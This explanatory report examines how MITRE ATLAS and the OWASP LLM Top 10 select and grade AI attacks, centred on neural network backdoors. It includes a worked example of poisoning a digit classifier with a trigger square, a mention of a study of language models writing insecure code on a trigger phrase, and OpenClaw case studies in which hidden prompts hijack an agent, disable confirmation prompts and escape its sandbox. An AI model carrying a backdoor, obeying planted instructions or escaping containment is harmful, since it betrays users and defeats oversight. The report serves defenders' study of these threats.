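# How MITRE ATLAS and OWASP decide which AI attacks to cover, and what that means for backdoor research

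## ATLAS, the OWASP lists and neural network backdoors

MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 lists are free public references on attacks against AI systems. MITRE, an American organization that runs federally funded research centers, maintains ATLAS (the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a catalog of attack methods with about a hundred main entries. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a nonprofit whose volunteers write short ranked lists of security risks. One of these lists covers software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

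MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists each have their own way of choosing which attacks to cover, and neither covers everything that researchers publish. Both serve working defenders, so they might favor attacks that criminals have already carried out for profit and add academic findings late. Backdoors are a good test of whether they do. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an input pattern or a phrase. ATLAS and OWASP both cover backdoors but classify them quite differently.

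### The ATLAS matrix

MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 from observations of real intrusions, according to Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, and arranged it in three levels. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of the attack, such as keeping access to a system or stealing data from it. A technique is one way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. ATLAS has the same levels, and its matrix shows each tactic as a column with its techniques underneath.

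The remaining parts of ATLAS are mitigations and case studies. A mitigation is a measure that prevents or detects one or more techniques. A case study describes one attack as a series of steps and matches each step to a technique. MITRE (2023) gives the example of an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, which caused losses of over $77 million. Other case studies record work by researchers. MITRE's release notes *October 2021* (2021) list a new case study on backdoors in the models inside mobile apps.

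The ATLAS technique Poison Training Data, for example, covers attacks that alter training data to change what a model learns. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS record, lists the technique under two tactics: Resource Development, where attackers assemble what they need, and Persistence, where they establish lasting access. The record links the technique to six mitigations and labels it "realized", the highest of MITRE's three grades for the evidence behind a technique.

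MITRE says its ATLAS catalog is based on real attacks and "realistic demonstrations", and the catalog's lowest evidence grade is for techniques that have worked only in research. Outside accounts tend to stress the real attacks. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a security company's guide, describes the catalog a little too narrowly, as based on documented incidents and red team findings rather than theory. (A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.)

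The ATLAS matrix has grown considerably since it opened with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). Several of those first techniques came from ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. Expel's guide, last revised in August 2026, lists 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, and an undated count by EC-Council, a training organization, puts the case studies at 57. The number of tactics has stayed close to 16 throughout. There is no sign of a ceiling, since the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

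### Ten places on an OWASP list

OWASP started in December 2001 and became a US nonprofit in 2004. It says volunteers create and maintain more than 275 projects. Several of these are "Top 10" lists, each for a different kind of software. The most relevant to this report is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM Top 10), first published in 2023. The second edition is labeled 2025, and OWASP (2026) dates the third to August 3, 2026.

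Each entry on the list describes a risk, sketches some attack scenarios and recommends defenses. The list is guidance: as the OECD's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* notes, it imposes no rules and no certification. Its order matters, because readers use it to set priorities. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 ranking:

1. Prompt injection (input that changes the model's behavior against the developer's intention)
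2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (a model with more permissions or freedom than its job needs)
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (use that runs up costs or blocks the service)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how an application stores and looks up text for the model)
10. Improper output handling

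An OWASP list has only ten entries, which is its main structural difference from ATLAS. To cover a new attack, OWASP has to drop an existing entry to make room or broaden one to include it. MITRE can add a technique to ATLAS without changing the others. Its September 2025 release added 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about AI agents, and the release notes list one renaming and no deletions.

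In 2026 OWASP widened existing entries in its LLM Top 10 and added no new ones. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) compares the list with the 2025 edition and shows that all ten entries continue earlier ones. Data and Model Poisoning now includes fine-tuning subversion, in which an attacker corrupts the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. System Prompt Leakage, which covered the developer's hidden instructions to the model, became Hidden Context Exposure and now also covers tool descriptions and retrieved documents. The 2025 edition had already widened at least one entry, turning denial of service into Unbounded Consumption, according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*.

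OWASP can also start a new list, as it did in December 2025 with a Top 10 for agentic applications, in which the model acts through tools and keeps a memory between sessions. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers it as an actor.

So an attack's absence means different things in the two catalogs. The LLM Top 10 may omit an attack only for lack of space, even if every volunteer thought it was real. ATLAS has no such constraint, so an attack is more likely missing because nobody submitted it, MITRE found the evidence too thin, or an existing technique already covered it. Inclusion differs too. OWASP chooses its ten by importance, whereas ATLAS does not rank its techniques, so a reader cannot tell from the matrix alone which of a hundred deserves attention first.

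### A backdoor in a small classifier

Consider a hypothetical classifier that reads handwritten digits on bank checks. Its training set has 10,000 images, each labeled from 0 to 9. An attacker who can edit the set picks 300 images (3 percent) of digits other than 9, draws a small black square in the corner of each, and changes their labels to 9. The bank then trains the classifier as usual.

Training adjusts the model until it makes few errors on those 10,000 images. The altered images show many different digits and share only the square, so the easiest way to fit them is to learn that a square in the corner means 9. When a check has no square, that rule doesn't apply, and the classifier still identifies digits by their shapes.

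Researchers describe the result with two measures:

- Clean accuracy = correct answers on ordinary test inputs ÷ all ordinary test inputs.
- Attack success rate = triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer ÷ all triggered inputs.

Suppose the bank has 2,000 test images, 200 for each digit. The classifier reads 1,960 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 98.0 percent. Without the poisoning, it would have read 1,962 correctly. To measure attack success, a tester who knows the trigger leaves out the 200 genuine 9s, because a correct reading of those would count as a success, and adds the square to the other 1,800 images. If the classifier now reads 1,746 of them as 9, the attack success rate is 97.0 percent. The tester should also run the same 1,800 images through a clean classifier. If it reads only 18 of them as 9, or 1 percent, then the square alone rarely causes a misreading,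 and the backdoor accounts for nearly the whole effect.

The attacker wants both numbers high. A backdoor that ruined clean accuracy would show up in the first routine test. Here the bank sees a loss of two images in 2,000 and has no reason to look further, because none of its test images contains the square. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* likewise says that a backdoor in a language model may leave its behavior unchanged until the trigger appears, which makes the backdoor hard to find by testing.

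In a language model the trigger is often a phrase, and the attacker's chosen answer can be a whole passage of text. *LLM04*, an article by the vendor LLM Armor, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which models wrote safe code until a set phrase appeared in the prompt, then wrote code with security holes. The two measures still apply, but someone has to decide what counts as a success, which isn't necessary when the output is a digit.

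### Data, weights and code

Poisoning the training data is only one way to plant a backdoor. In the check reader example, the attacker never touched the model, and the bank created the backdoor itself by training on the poisoned data. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* technique covers this route, whether the attacker changes the data, the labels or both.

An attacker with access to the model itself can change its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's answers. The attacker can edit them directly, or train the model a little further on triggered examples and then pass it on. The victim's own training data may be clean in that case. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* covers this, but its definition also includes training on poisoned data, so the check reader fits two ATLAS entries.

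The remaining route is to change the model's code, meaning the layout of its calculations. An attacker could add a small second network that looks for the square and overrides the answer when it finds one. The original weights can stay unchanged, so inspecting them or the training data would not reveal the backdoor. MITRE's *Modify AI Model Architecture* describes such an added network as "effectively creating a backdoor".

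Planting is also just one part of the attack. The model has to reach a victim, for which ATLAS has MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models*, and someone has to present the trigger, for which it has MITRE's *Insert Backdoor Trigger*. A single backdoor attack can thus touch several entries:

| ATLAS entry | Identifier | Part of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Training Data | AML.T0020 | Planting through data or labels |
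| Poison AI Model | AML.T0018.000 | Planting in the weights, by any method |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | AML.T0018.001 | Planting in the model's code |
| Publish Poisoned Models | AML.T0058 | Delivery through a public site |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | AML.T0043.004 | Activation when the model is in use |

Malware inside a model file is different from a backdoor in the neural network itself, although people often call both backdoors. Some file formats can carry code that runs on the victim's computer as soon as someone loads the model, with no trigger needed in the model's input. According to MITRE's *Embed Malware* entry, such a model may still work as expected. OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry covers both kinds of attack, and its reading list includes a report on malicious model files with a "silent backdoor" alongside the Anthropic paper. Unless a count of backdoor incidents separates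 the two, it will mix attacks on computers with attacks on what a model has learned.

### Coverage and lag

Coverage here means which of three ways a catalog treats an attack. An attack has its own entry when the catalog defines it under a separate heading, as ATLAS does with inserting a backdoor trigger. It is folded in when a broader entry names or describes it. For example, the poisoning entry in OWASP's 2025 LLM Top 10 discusses backdoors and gives a scenario in which one lets an attacker bypass a login, but no entry has "backdoor" in its title. An attack is absent when no entry describes it under any name.

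ATLAS can cover an attack without giving it a separate entry. In clean-label poisoning, for example, the attacker alters training examples but leaves every label correct, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. None of the ATLAS entries in the table has that name, but the text of Poison Training Data says that poisoning may or may not require changes to the labels, so that entry covers clean-label attacks. Someone who searched only the titles would wrongly conclude that ATLAS leaves them out.

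The titles of ATLAS techniques also change. A Japanese translation, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, links to the ATLAS technique AML.T0018 under the name "Backdoor ML Model". MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* has the same identifier but a broader name, and it still covers backdoors as well as malware.

One has to read a whole catalog before calling an attack absent from it. The 2025 poisoning entry in the OWASP LLM Top 10 does not cover backdoors in a model's architecture, but the list also has a supply chain entry on model integrity that could.

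Folding an attack into a broader entry still loses information about it. In ATLAS, the attack has no identifier of its own for a case study to cite, and it shares the broader technique's evidence grade. Poison Training Data is labeled "realized", but readers cannot tell from that whether anyone has used a clean-label attack outside a laboratory. On an OWASP list, the attack shares the broader entry's rank. Data and Model Poisoning ranked fifth in 2026, which does not show where backdoors alone would have ranked.

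Lag is the time from an attack's first publication to its first appearance in a catalog, either within a broader entry or as its own entry. If an attack first appears within a broader entry and later gets its own, both dates are worth giving, since using only the first may understate the lag and using only the second may overstate it. An attack that is still absent has no lag yet, so only the time since its publication can be given.

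Part of any lag comes from launch dates and publishing schedules rather than editorial choice. An attack from January 2020 could not have entered ATLAS until the site opened 17 months later, or the LLM Top 10 until the list was first published in 2023. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. The LLM Top 10 has had three editions since 2023, and a paper that came out in September 2026, a month after the latest edition, cannot appear before the next one, however strong its evidence.

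## How techniques and case studies enter ATLAS

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE published in October 2020. They borrowed the layout of ATT&CK and started with attacks they had vetted as effective against systems in everyday use rather than laboratory models.

Microsoft wanted to reach security analysts, the people who watch an organization's computers for attacks. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), 25 of the 28 businesses it surveyed lacked the right tools to protect their machine learning systems, and analysts generally saw the danger as a future problem. Vetted attacks would let them focus on realistic threats. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed AI work at MITRE, gave a similar reason in an interview MITRE published, saying that people who try to imagine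 every possible attack never get anywhere. His colleague Charles Clancy added that organizations would share data on real attacks only through a neutral party they trusted to protect their privacy, and offered MITRE as that party.

The 2020 standard was about the target of an attack. It did not require a criminal, a profit or a victim, so a researcher could meet it by fooling a commercial malware scanner. Academics were also involved in the project from the start. The eleven other organizations that contributed to the launch included the University of Toronto, Cardiff University and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as well as companies such as IBM, NVIDIA and Airbus.

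MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021, with its own website. This affects measurements of lag because an attack could have appeared in the original matrix up to eight months earlier.

### The first written conditions

MITRE's *Feedback and Contact Information*, an undated page of the original project, invites corrections from the public and announces a workshop planned for early 2021, but it sets no conditions for case studies. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the project's main page on the code-sharing site GitHub, does set some. It asks contributors to consider three points before they submit a case study:

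- The attack exploits a vulnerability and compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine learning system. In other words, it exposes something private, corrupts the results or stops the system from working.
- The target was "a production, commercial ML system", either an online service or a model inside a device or app.
- The contributor has permission to share the information or has published the research, and has practiced responsible disclosure, which normally means warning the vendor first.

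MITRE welcomed case studies from industry and academic researchers. A contributor emailed a summary of the attack and a mapping of it to the matrix.

The condition about commercial systems matters most for backdoors. Suppose a researcher poisons 3 percent of a public set of digit images, trains a classifier like the previous section's check reader on the set, and measures a 97 percent attack success rate. The work fails the condition because the researcher has not attacked anyone's product. If the researcher instead gets the poisoned images into the training data of a check-reading service that banks buy, the work meets the condition, even if no bank loses any money. Backdoor researchers often train the victim model themselves, because that is cheap and harms nobody. Under these conditions, papers based on such models would not have become case studies, however good the evidence.

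The conditions applied to case studies, not techniques, and they may no longer be in force because they appear on the page of a project that MITRE has since replaced. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2022), the short description that accompanies the newer project, gives a wider basis for the catalog as a whole: real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research". A technique can therefore enter ATLAS based on research alone, with the lowest evidence grade, "feasible".

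### From submission to release

Anyone can propose a change to ATLAS. Contributors to the 2020 matrix could suggest corrections or send in case studies. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since added workflows for proposing techniques, mitigations, case studies and broader updates.

Contributors now submit case studies as structured files. The ATLAS website checks each uploaded file against a schema, according to MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the guide to the public files behind the catalog. The schema specifies which fields a file may or must contain and the form each one takes. The check is automatic and covers only the file's form, such as whether a field is missing, not whether the attack would work outside a laboratory. The schema and the separate contributing guide in the same repository are the best starting points for a submission, since the older project's email instructions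 may be out of date.

Most of the work in writing a case study is splitting the attack into ordered steps and matching each step to a technique. For an attack on a commercial check reader, altering the training images would match Poison Training Data, and presenting a check with the black square would match Insert Backdoor Trigger. The attacker may also have had to steal an employee's password to reach the images, and the case study is incomplete without that step even though it doesn't involve AI. MITRE made room for such steps early on by importing material from ATT&CK. Fourteen of the 16 tactics in MITRE's June 2021 release came from ATT&CK, as did several techniques that the case studies used.

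The mapping also affects the technique pages, which have each displayed examples from the case studies since October 2021, according to MITRE's release notes for that month. Readers can see who has used a technique and how.

When a step fits no existing technique, MITRE can add a new one or broaden an old one. It did both in September 2025. Alongside the 15 additions, it renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation, which is broad enough to cover an agent's misuse of any tool, not just a plugin. How different a step must be to deserve its own technique is a matter of judgment. Neither the release notes nor MITRE's introductions to ATLAS and its data contain a test for this.

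Those documents also don't state a minimum amount of evidence, such as a number of independent demonstrations or a requirement for peer review. The closest they come to a threshold is the definition of the feasible grade, which requires that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security staff, describes every technique as backed by either published research or a documented incident. If that is right, one convincing paper could be enough for MITRE to add a technique, though MITRE doesn't necessarily add one for every such paper.

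Microsoft and MITRE shared the vetting of proposals in 2020. Today contributors send proposals to the ATLAS team at MITRE, which decides what to publish. The release notes list what the team added but not what it rejected, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate a rejection rate or tell whether anyone ever proposed an attack that is missing from ATLAS.

Once the team accepts an entry, it has to wait for a release. The MITRE updates page shows releases in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, an average of about one every three months, but the gaps were uneven. The one after March 2024 lasted seven months. MITRE now publishes releases monthly and names them by date, as in ATLAS 2026.05 for May 2026. Waiting for a release could once have delayed an attack's appearance in ATLAS by half a year, and should now delay it by about a month at most, in addition to the time MITRE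 needs for review.

Organizations that have suffered an attack and do not want to publish the details can instead report it to MITRE through AI Incident Sharing. MITRE accepts reports from anyone and shares protected, anonymized data with a community of trusted contributors. A report does not by itself create a public case study, so MITRE may know of more real attacks than appear in ATLAS.

### ATT&CK's stricter rule

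MITRE has a much stricter rule for ATT&CK. *Contribute*, its guidance for people who want to add to ATT&CK, limits the catalog to behavior that adversaries have used in real intrusions. It excludes hypothetical techniques, "lab-only proofs of concept" and anything seen only in red team exercises.

| | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a technique | Use by a real adversary | Real-world observation, red team demonstration or academic research |
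| Attack shown only in a laboratory | Excluded | Possible, at the lowest evidence grade |
| Attack used only by red teams | Excluded | Possible |
| What to send | A description, proof of adversary use, the closest existing technique and how the new one differs | For a case study, a file with steps matched to techniques |
| Releases | About every six months | Monthly |

ATT&CK contributors must also search the catalog first and tell MITRE which entries they checked. If an existing technique covers the behavior, MITRE will not create a new one, though it often uses the contribution to strengthen the existing entry. MITRE prioritizes commonly used behavior with clear public references, and it warns that it may not answer every submission.

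ATLAS does not share ATT&CK's rule that a technique must be seen in a real attack before it is added. Under that rule, ATLAS would necessarily lag behind academic work, because a backdoor method described in a paper could not be added until someone caught a criminal using it, and a backdoor that worked perfectly might never be discovered. Without the rule, any preference for observed attacks must come from what people submit or what MITRE chooses to investigate.

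Not every ATLAS technique is based on a real attacker's actions. A reader who knows ATT&CK well could reasonably assume otherwise, because the two catalogs are easy to confuse.

### Who supplies the material

Much of the recent material came through Secure AI, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The center does research together with member companies, and it set up Secure AI in 2024 so that they could help to strengthen ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for their part in the phase that ended in April 2026:

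- **Banks:** Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered
- **Security companies:** AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet
- **Technology and consulting:** Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft and Sopra Steria
- **Other industries:** HCA Healthcare, Siemens and Verizon Business

According to Cunningham and Dotter, the project helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. These are the project's own figures, and "helped" could mean anything from writing an entry to commenting on a draft. Expel counted 178 techniques and sub-techniques in August 2026, so 45 would be about a quarter of the catalog.

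The list of 16 includes no universities, though three academic institutions took part in 2020. Individual academics can still submit their work, and company researchers read papers. But companies will naturally bring the problems they encounter in their own systems, and in 2025 and 2026 many of those problems involved AI agents. Cunningham and Dotter name agents and large language models as a main area of the project's expansion.

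The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on the seven agent techniques and eight sub-techniques released in September 2025. They include stealing passwords from an agent's settings, finding out which tools it can use and sending data out through those tools. None of them concerns a backdoor in a model's weights. The one with the most similar name is AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which the attacker plants false or malicious text in the agent's memory or in a conversation. This does not change the model, so clearing the memory should remove the problem, whereas it would not remove a backdoor that the model learned in training.

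MITRE also accepts unsolicited submissions. The same release included one new case study, which MITRE credits to a user submission. This shows that a contributor need not belong to the center, but one case study is too few to show how well that route works.

### OpenClaw, from event to entry

MITRE can add material quickly when it looks for it, as it did in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. OpenClaw spread fast, and security researchers soon began to find vulnerabilities in it. MITRE (2026) investigated four of their findings and published a report on February 9.

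| Date in 2026 | What the researchers did | Case study | Days until the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 25 | Found hundreds of control interfaces open to the internet, and obtained passwords and full control inside the agent's container | AML.CS0048 | 15 |
| January 26 | Shared an add-on, or "skill", with a malicious prompt hidden inside it | AML.CS0049 | 14 |
| February 1 | Built a web page that took over the user's computer after one click | AML.CS0050 | 8 |
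| February 3 | Used hidden instructions on a web page to turn the agent into a remotely controlled implant | AML.CS0051 | 6 |

The one-click attack illustrates the mapping. The user follows a link to the attacker's page, which makes the user's browser send commands to OpenClaw (cross-site request forgery) that change the agent's settings. The new settings let the attacker turn off confirmation prompts, escape the sandbox meant to contain the agent, and run commands directly on the computer. The whole attack takes milliseconds. In ordinary security work it would count as a software flaw, and it has a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability in a specific product.

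Three techniques in MITRE's report match these steps closely:

1. Following the link: User Execution: Malicious Link
2. Changing the settings: Modify AI Agent Configuration
3. Breaking out of the sandbox: Escape to Host

For all three, MITRE gave the mitigations as "Still Under Investigation". It evidently does not wait for a defense before it publishes an attack.

MITRE says the investigation found seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but it does not mark which seven. Several entries in its table, including Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning, cannot be among them because they had been in ATLAS since September 2025. "Unique" is also hard to take literally, because MITRE adds that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or realized elsewhere.

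In the table's row for AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model, MITRE notes that OpenClaw relies on an outside language model without checking the data used to fine-tune it. A backdoor could enter that way. None of the four summaries describes a tampered model, so MITRE seems to have included this weakness because an attacker could exploit it rather than because anyone had done so in these cases.

MITRE wrote the OpenClaw case studies from findings that researchers had already reported, without waiting for anyone to submit a form. The Secure AI project helped, and Sundar (2026) thanks its lead by role in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. Cunningham and Dotter credit the same project with the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, almost certainly this one, since MITRE describes the OpenClaw investigation as the first in a series. The new format is meant to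 get guidance to defenders soon after a major event.

MITRE's quick response suggests that ATLAS does not wait until criminals have made money from an attack. Researchers carried out all four attacks, and MITRE assigned them case study numbers within 15 days. ATT&CK would have required evidence of use by a real adversary before adding a new technique based on them. However, the target, OpenClaw, was a popular product that people were running on their own computers. That is close to the 2020 standard of a production system, although OpenClaw is open source and not a commercial service. MITRE has no comparable reason to act quickly on a backdoor paper about a model that the researchers trained themselves.

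MITRE's conclusions about frequency need more caution. MITRE graphed the four attacks and picked out the most common techniques, including prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to an agent's configuration. Sundar calls these the "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". With only four attacks, all by researchers, the graph shows what researchers tried first on a new product. It is not evidence that criminals try the same techniques, though they may well do so.

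### Incidents and exercises

ATLAS case studies are either incidents, which are attacks by real adversaries, or exercises, which are attacks by researchers or red teams. The tax authority fraud in the previous section is an incident. The four OpenClaw cases fit the definition of an exercise, although MITRE's report collectively calls them "critical incidents" and uses "exercise" only for the one-click attack.

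This loose use of "incident" is common, and it makes ATLAS look more like a record of crime than it is. EC-Council describes all 57 case studies in its count as "real-world", and CyberDefenders calls them real attacks on real systems. Both descriptions are fair if a researcher's test on a live product counts as a real attack, but neither shows how many of the cases involved criminal attackers. EC-Council does not break down its total by type, and MITRE's release notes for September 2025 give only a total of 33. These figures therefore do not show whether ATLAS consists mostly of observed crime or mostly of research.

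The growth in the total is easier to estimate. The two case studies that MITRE added in October 2021 brought the total to 15 and are numbered 13 and 14, so the numbering starts at zero. The last OpenClaw case, number 51, would then be the 52nd. If MITRE skipped no numbers and deleted nothing, it added about 19 case studies in the five months after September 2025, after taking more than four years to add the previous 20.

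## How ATLAS grades the evidence behind a technique

MITRE gives each ATLAS technique one of three grades for the evidence behind it. It introduced the grades in September 2025 with version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data, in a field called Technique Maturity. The release notes from MITRE define them as follows:

- Feasible: someone has made the technique work "in a research or academic setting".
- Demonstrated: a red team exercise or other demonstration has shown it to be effective "on a realistic AI-enabled system".
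- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a "real-world incident" that targeted an AI-enabled system.

The field began in the data file that other software reads. MITRE later added a filter for it to the matrix on the ATLAS website. Cunningham and Dotter announced the filter in May 2026 as a way to prioritize "emerging versus mature threats".

The grades reflect only the kind of evidence for a technique, not how often attacks happen or how much damage they do. A technique that works 97 percent of the time in a laboratory is graded "feasible" until a real adversary uses it, and even one clumsy attack is then enough to make it "realized".

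### Where one grade ends and the next begins

The boundary between feasible and demonstrated depends on the word "realistic", which the release notes don't explain. In the hypothetical check reader example, a researcher who trains a small classifier on public digit images and plants a backdoor in it has shown that the technique is feasible, while a red team that plants one in the bank's live system has demonstrated it. A team might also plant one in a test copy of the bank's whole process, with the same software and the same checks on incoming data. That should count as a demonstration too, because the copy is realistic even though the bank doesn't use it. If so, "demonstrated" is easier to reach than MITRE's 2020 condition for case studies, which required a production, commercial system.

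An academic attack on a commercial product fits both definitions, because "feasible" describes the setting of the work and "demonstrated" mostly describes the target. The higher grade, "demonstrated", is the sensible choice, and MITRE seems to use it. For example, MITRE's July 2026 data includes a technique called Call Chains, in which an attacker looks for places where an application passes a model's output to code that will run it. MITRE grades the technique "demonstrated", and the entry's only reference is an academic paper on vulnerabilities in applications built on language models.

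MITRE's treatment of the OpenClaw attacks is consistent with this. The one-click attack used the techniques Malicious Link and Modify AI Agent Configuration, and both were still graded "demonstrated" in July. MITRE therefore did not count the researchers as threat actors, despite calling the cases "critical incidents" in its report.

The release notes set no standard of proof for "realized". They don't specify whether a victim's own account is enough, or whether the attack has to succeed. They don't mention motive either, so an attack carried out for espionage or as a prank should count as much as one carried out for theft.

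The requirement that the incident target an AI-enabled system matters more. ATLAS grades OS Credential Dumping (copying passwords from a computer's memory or system files) as only "demonstrated". But criminals certainly use the technique, because it is also in ATT&CK, which accepts only behavior that adversaries have used in real intrusions. The lower grade makes sense if ATLAS counts only attacks on AI systems.

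Some grades are harder to explain. MITRE grades Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, which covers fraud with cloned voices and faces, as "feasible", even though its description of the technique cites many real cases, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE may have reasoned that these frauds targeted people rather than AI systems. Or the grades may follow the ATLAS case studies, so that a technique stays "feasible" until a case study includes it.

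Two nearly identical entries make the case-study explanation more likely. ATLAS grades Extract LLM System Prompt as "feasible" but grades System Prompt, a sub-technique about discovering the same hidden instructions, as "demonstrated". The difference probably comes from which entry the case study writers chose, so a grade of "feasible" may mean only that ATLAS has no case study of the technique yet.

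### How many techniques have each grade

The following counts are for the 143 techniques and sub-techniques numbered AML.T0000 to AML.T0090 in MITRE's July 2026 release:

| Grade | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 4 | 11 | 15 | 10% |
| Demonstrated | 36 | 35 | 71 | 50% |
| Realized | 37 | 20 | 57 | 40% |
| All | 77 | 66 | 143 | 100% |

These make up about four-fifths of the catalog, if Expel's August total of 178 is for the same release. The higher-numbered entries are mostly newer, so the proportions for the whole catalog may differ somewhat.

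Of the 143 entries, 86 (60 percent) have a grade below "realized", so ATLAS is not limited to attacks that criminals have carried out. Most of the 86 are graded "demonstrated", and only 15 have the grade for research alone.

Nine of those 15 "feasible" entries date from May 2021, the earliest creation date among the 143. One is Invert AI Model, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. MITRE therefore accepted techniques on research evidence from the start, four years before it had a grade for them. "Emerging" is also a poor description of the lowest grade, since most of its techniques are five years old.

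MITRE still adds techniques on this basis. In March 2026 it added Resource-Intensive Queries, which covers inputs designed to waste computing power. MITRE cites an academic paper on such inputs and the 2025 OWASP LLM Top 10, but no incident, and grades the technique "feasible".

The threshold for entry is therefore lower than many descriptions of ATLAS suggest. MITRE's own summary, which predates the grades, mentions real attacks and realistic demonstrations, which correspond to only the upper two grades. Still, 15 entries is few compared with all the published academic research on attacking AI. Either MITRE seldom adds a technique on research alone, or techniques tend to gain stronger evidence soon after they enter, but a single release isn't enough to tell which.

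### The grades of the backdoor techniques

By July 2026, MITRE had changed several of the names and identifiers given earlier. It renamed Poison Training Data to Training Data Poisoning but kept the same identifier. It also removed Publish Poisoned Datasets (AML.T0019) and Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058) from their old places in the data, and now refers to them as sub-techniques of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115).

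ATLAS also has a new entry, Modify Prompt Construction Logic. Some model files include a template that assembles the text sent to the model, and an attacker can hide instructions there without changing the weights.

The table lists MITRE's July 2026 grades for the entries that cover backdoors or the ways they reach a victim. The last column matters because a broad entry's grade can be based on something other than a backdoor.

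| ATLAS entry | Identifier | Grade | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning | AML.T0020 | Realized | Bias, errors, general loss of performance |
| Manipulate AI Model | AML.T0018 | Realized | Everything in the next four rows |
| Poison AI Model | AML.T0018.000 | Demonstrated | General loss of performance |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | AML.T0018.001 | Demonstrated | Removed categories, wasted computation |
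| Embed Malware | AML.T0018.002 | Realized | Covers malware only |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | AML.T0018.003 | Demonstrated | Hidden instructions that are always active |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | AML.T0043.004 | Demonstrated | Nothing else |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | AML.T0010 | Realized | Everything in the next six rows |
| Hardware | AML.T0010.000 | Feasible | Any tampering with chips or devices |
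| AI Software | AML.T0010.001 | Realized | Malicious software packages |
| Data | AML.T0010.002 | Realized | Ordinary malware in datasets |
| Model | AML.T0010.003 | Realized | Ordinary malware in model files |
| Container Registry | AML.T0010.004 | Demonstrated | Any tampered software image |
| AI Agent Tool | AML.T0010.005 | Realized | Malicious tools for agents |

PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* lists the grade for published datasets as "demonstrated" under the old identifier. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalog of defenses, defines the technique for published models but gives no grade. Readers can look up the current grades of both under AML.T0115.

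The entries closest to a backdoor in the neural network itself are Poison AI Model, Modify AI Model Architecture and Insert Backdoor Trigger. MITRE grades all three as "demonstrated". Under its definitions, this means backdoors have worked on realistic systems, not only in the laboratory, but none of the three has a recorded use by a real attacker.

MITRE labels Insert Backdoor Trigger as relevant only to "Predictive AI", meaning systems such as classifiers, and its description refers to a "perceptual trigger". Poison AI Model is also labeled for generative and agentic AI. ATLAS therefore covers planting a backdoor in a language model, but doesn't clearly cover triggering it with a phrase in a prompt. Two entries with similar names, LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered and Activation Triggers, instead concern events, such as an incoming email, that set off an AI agent.

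### How a broad technique becomes "realized"

ATLAS can grade a broad technique as "realized" because of an incident that involved no backdoor. This is probably true of Manipulate AI Model. Only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, is "realized", and it consists of putting ordinary malicious code inside a model file.

The grades of other techniques fit this explanation. Twenty of the techniques counted above have sub-techniques. The main technique has the same grade as its highest-graded sub-technique in 17 cases and a higher grade in the other three. Malware alone would therefore be enough to make Manipulate AI Model "realized". MITRE could also have matched an incident directly to the main technique, so the grades don't rule out a real backdoor attack, but they provide no evidence of one.

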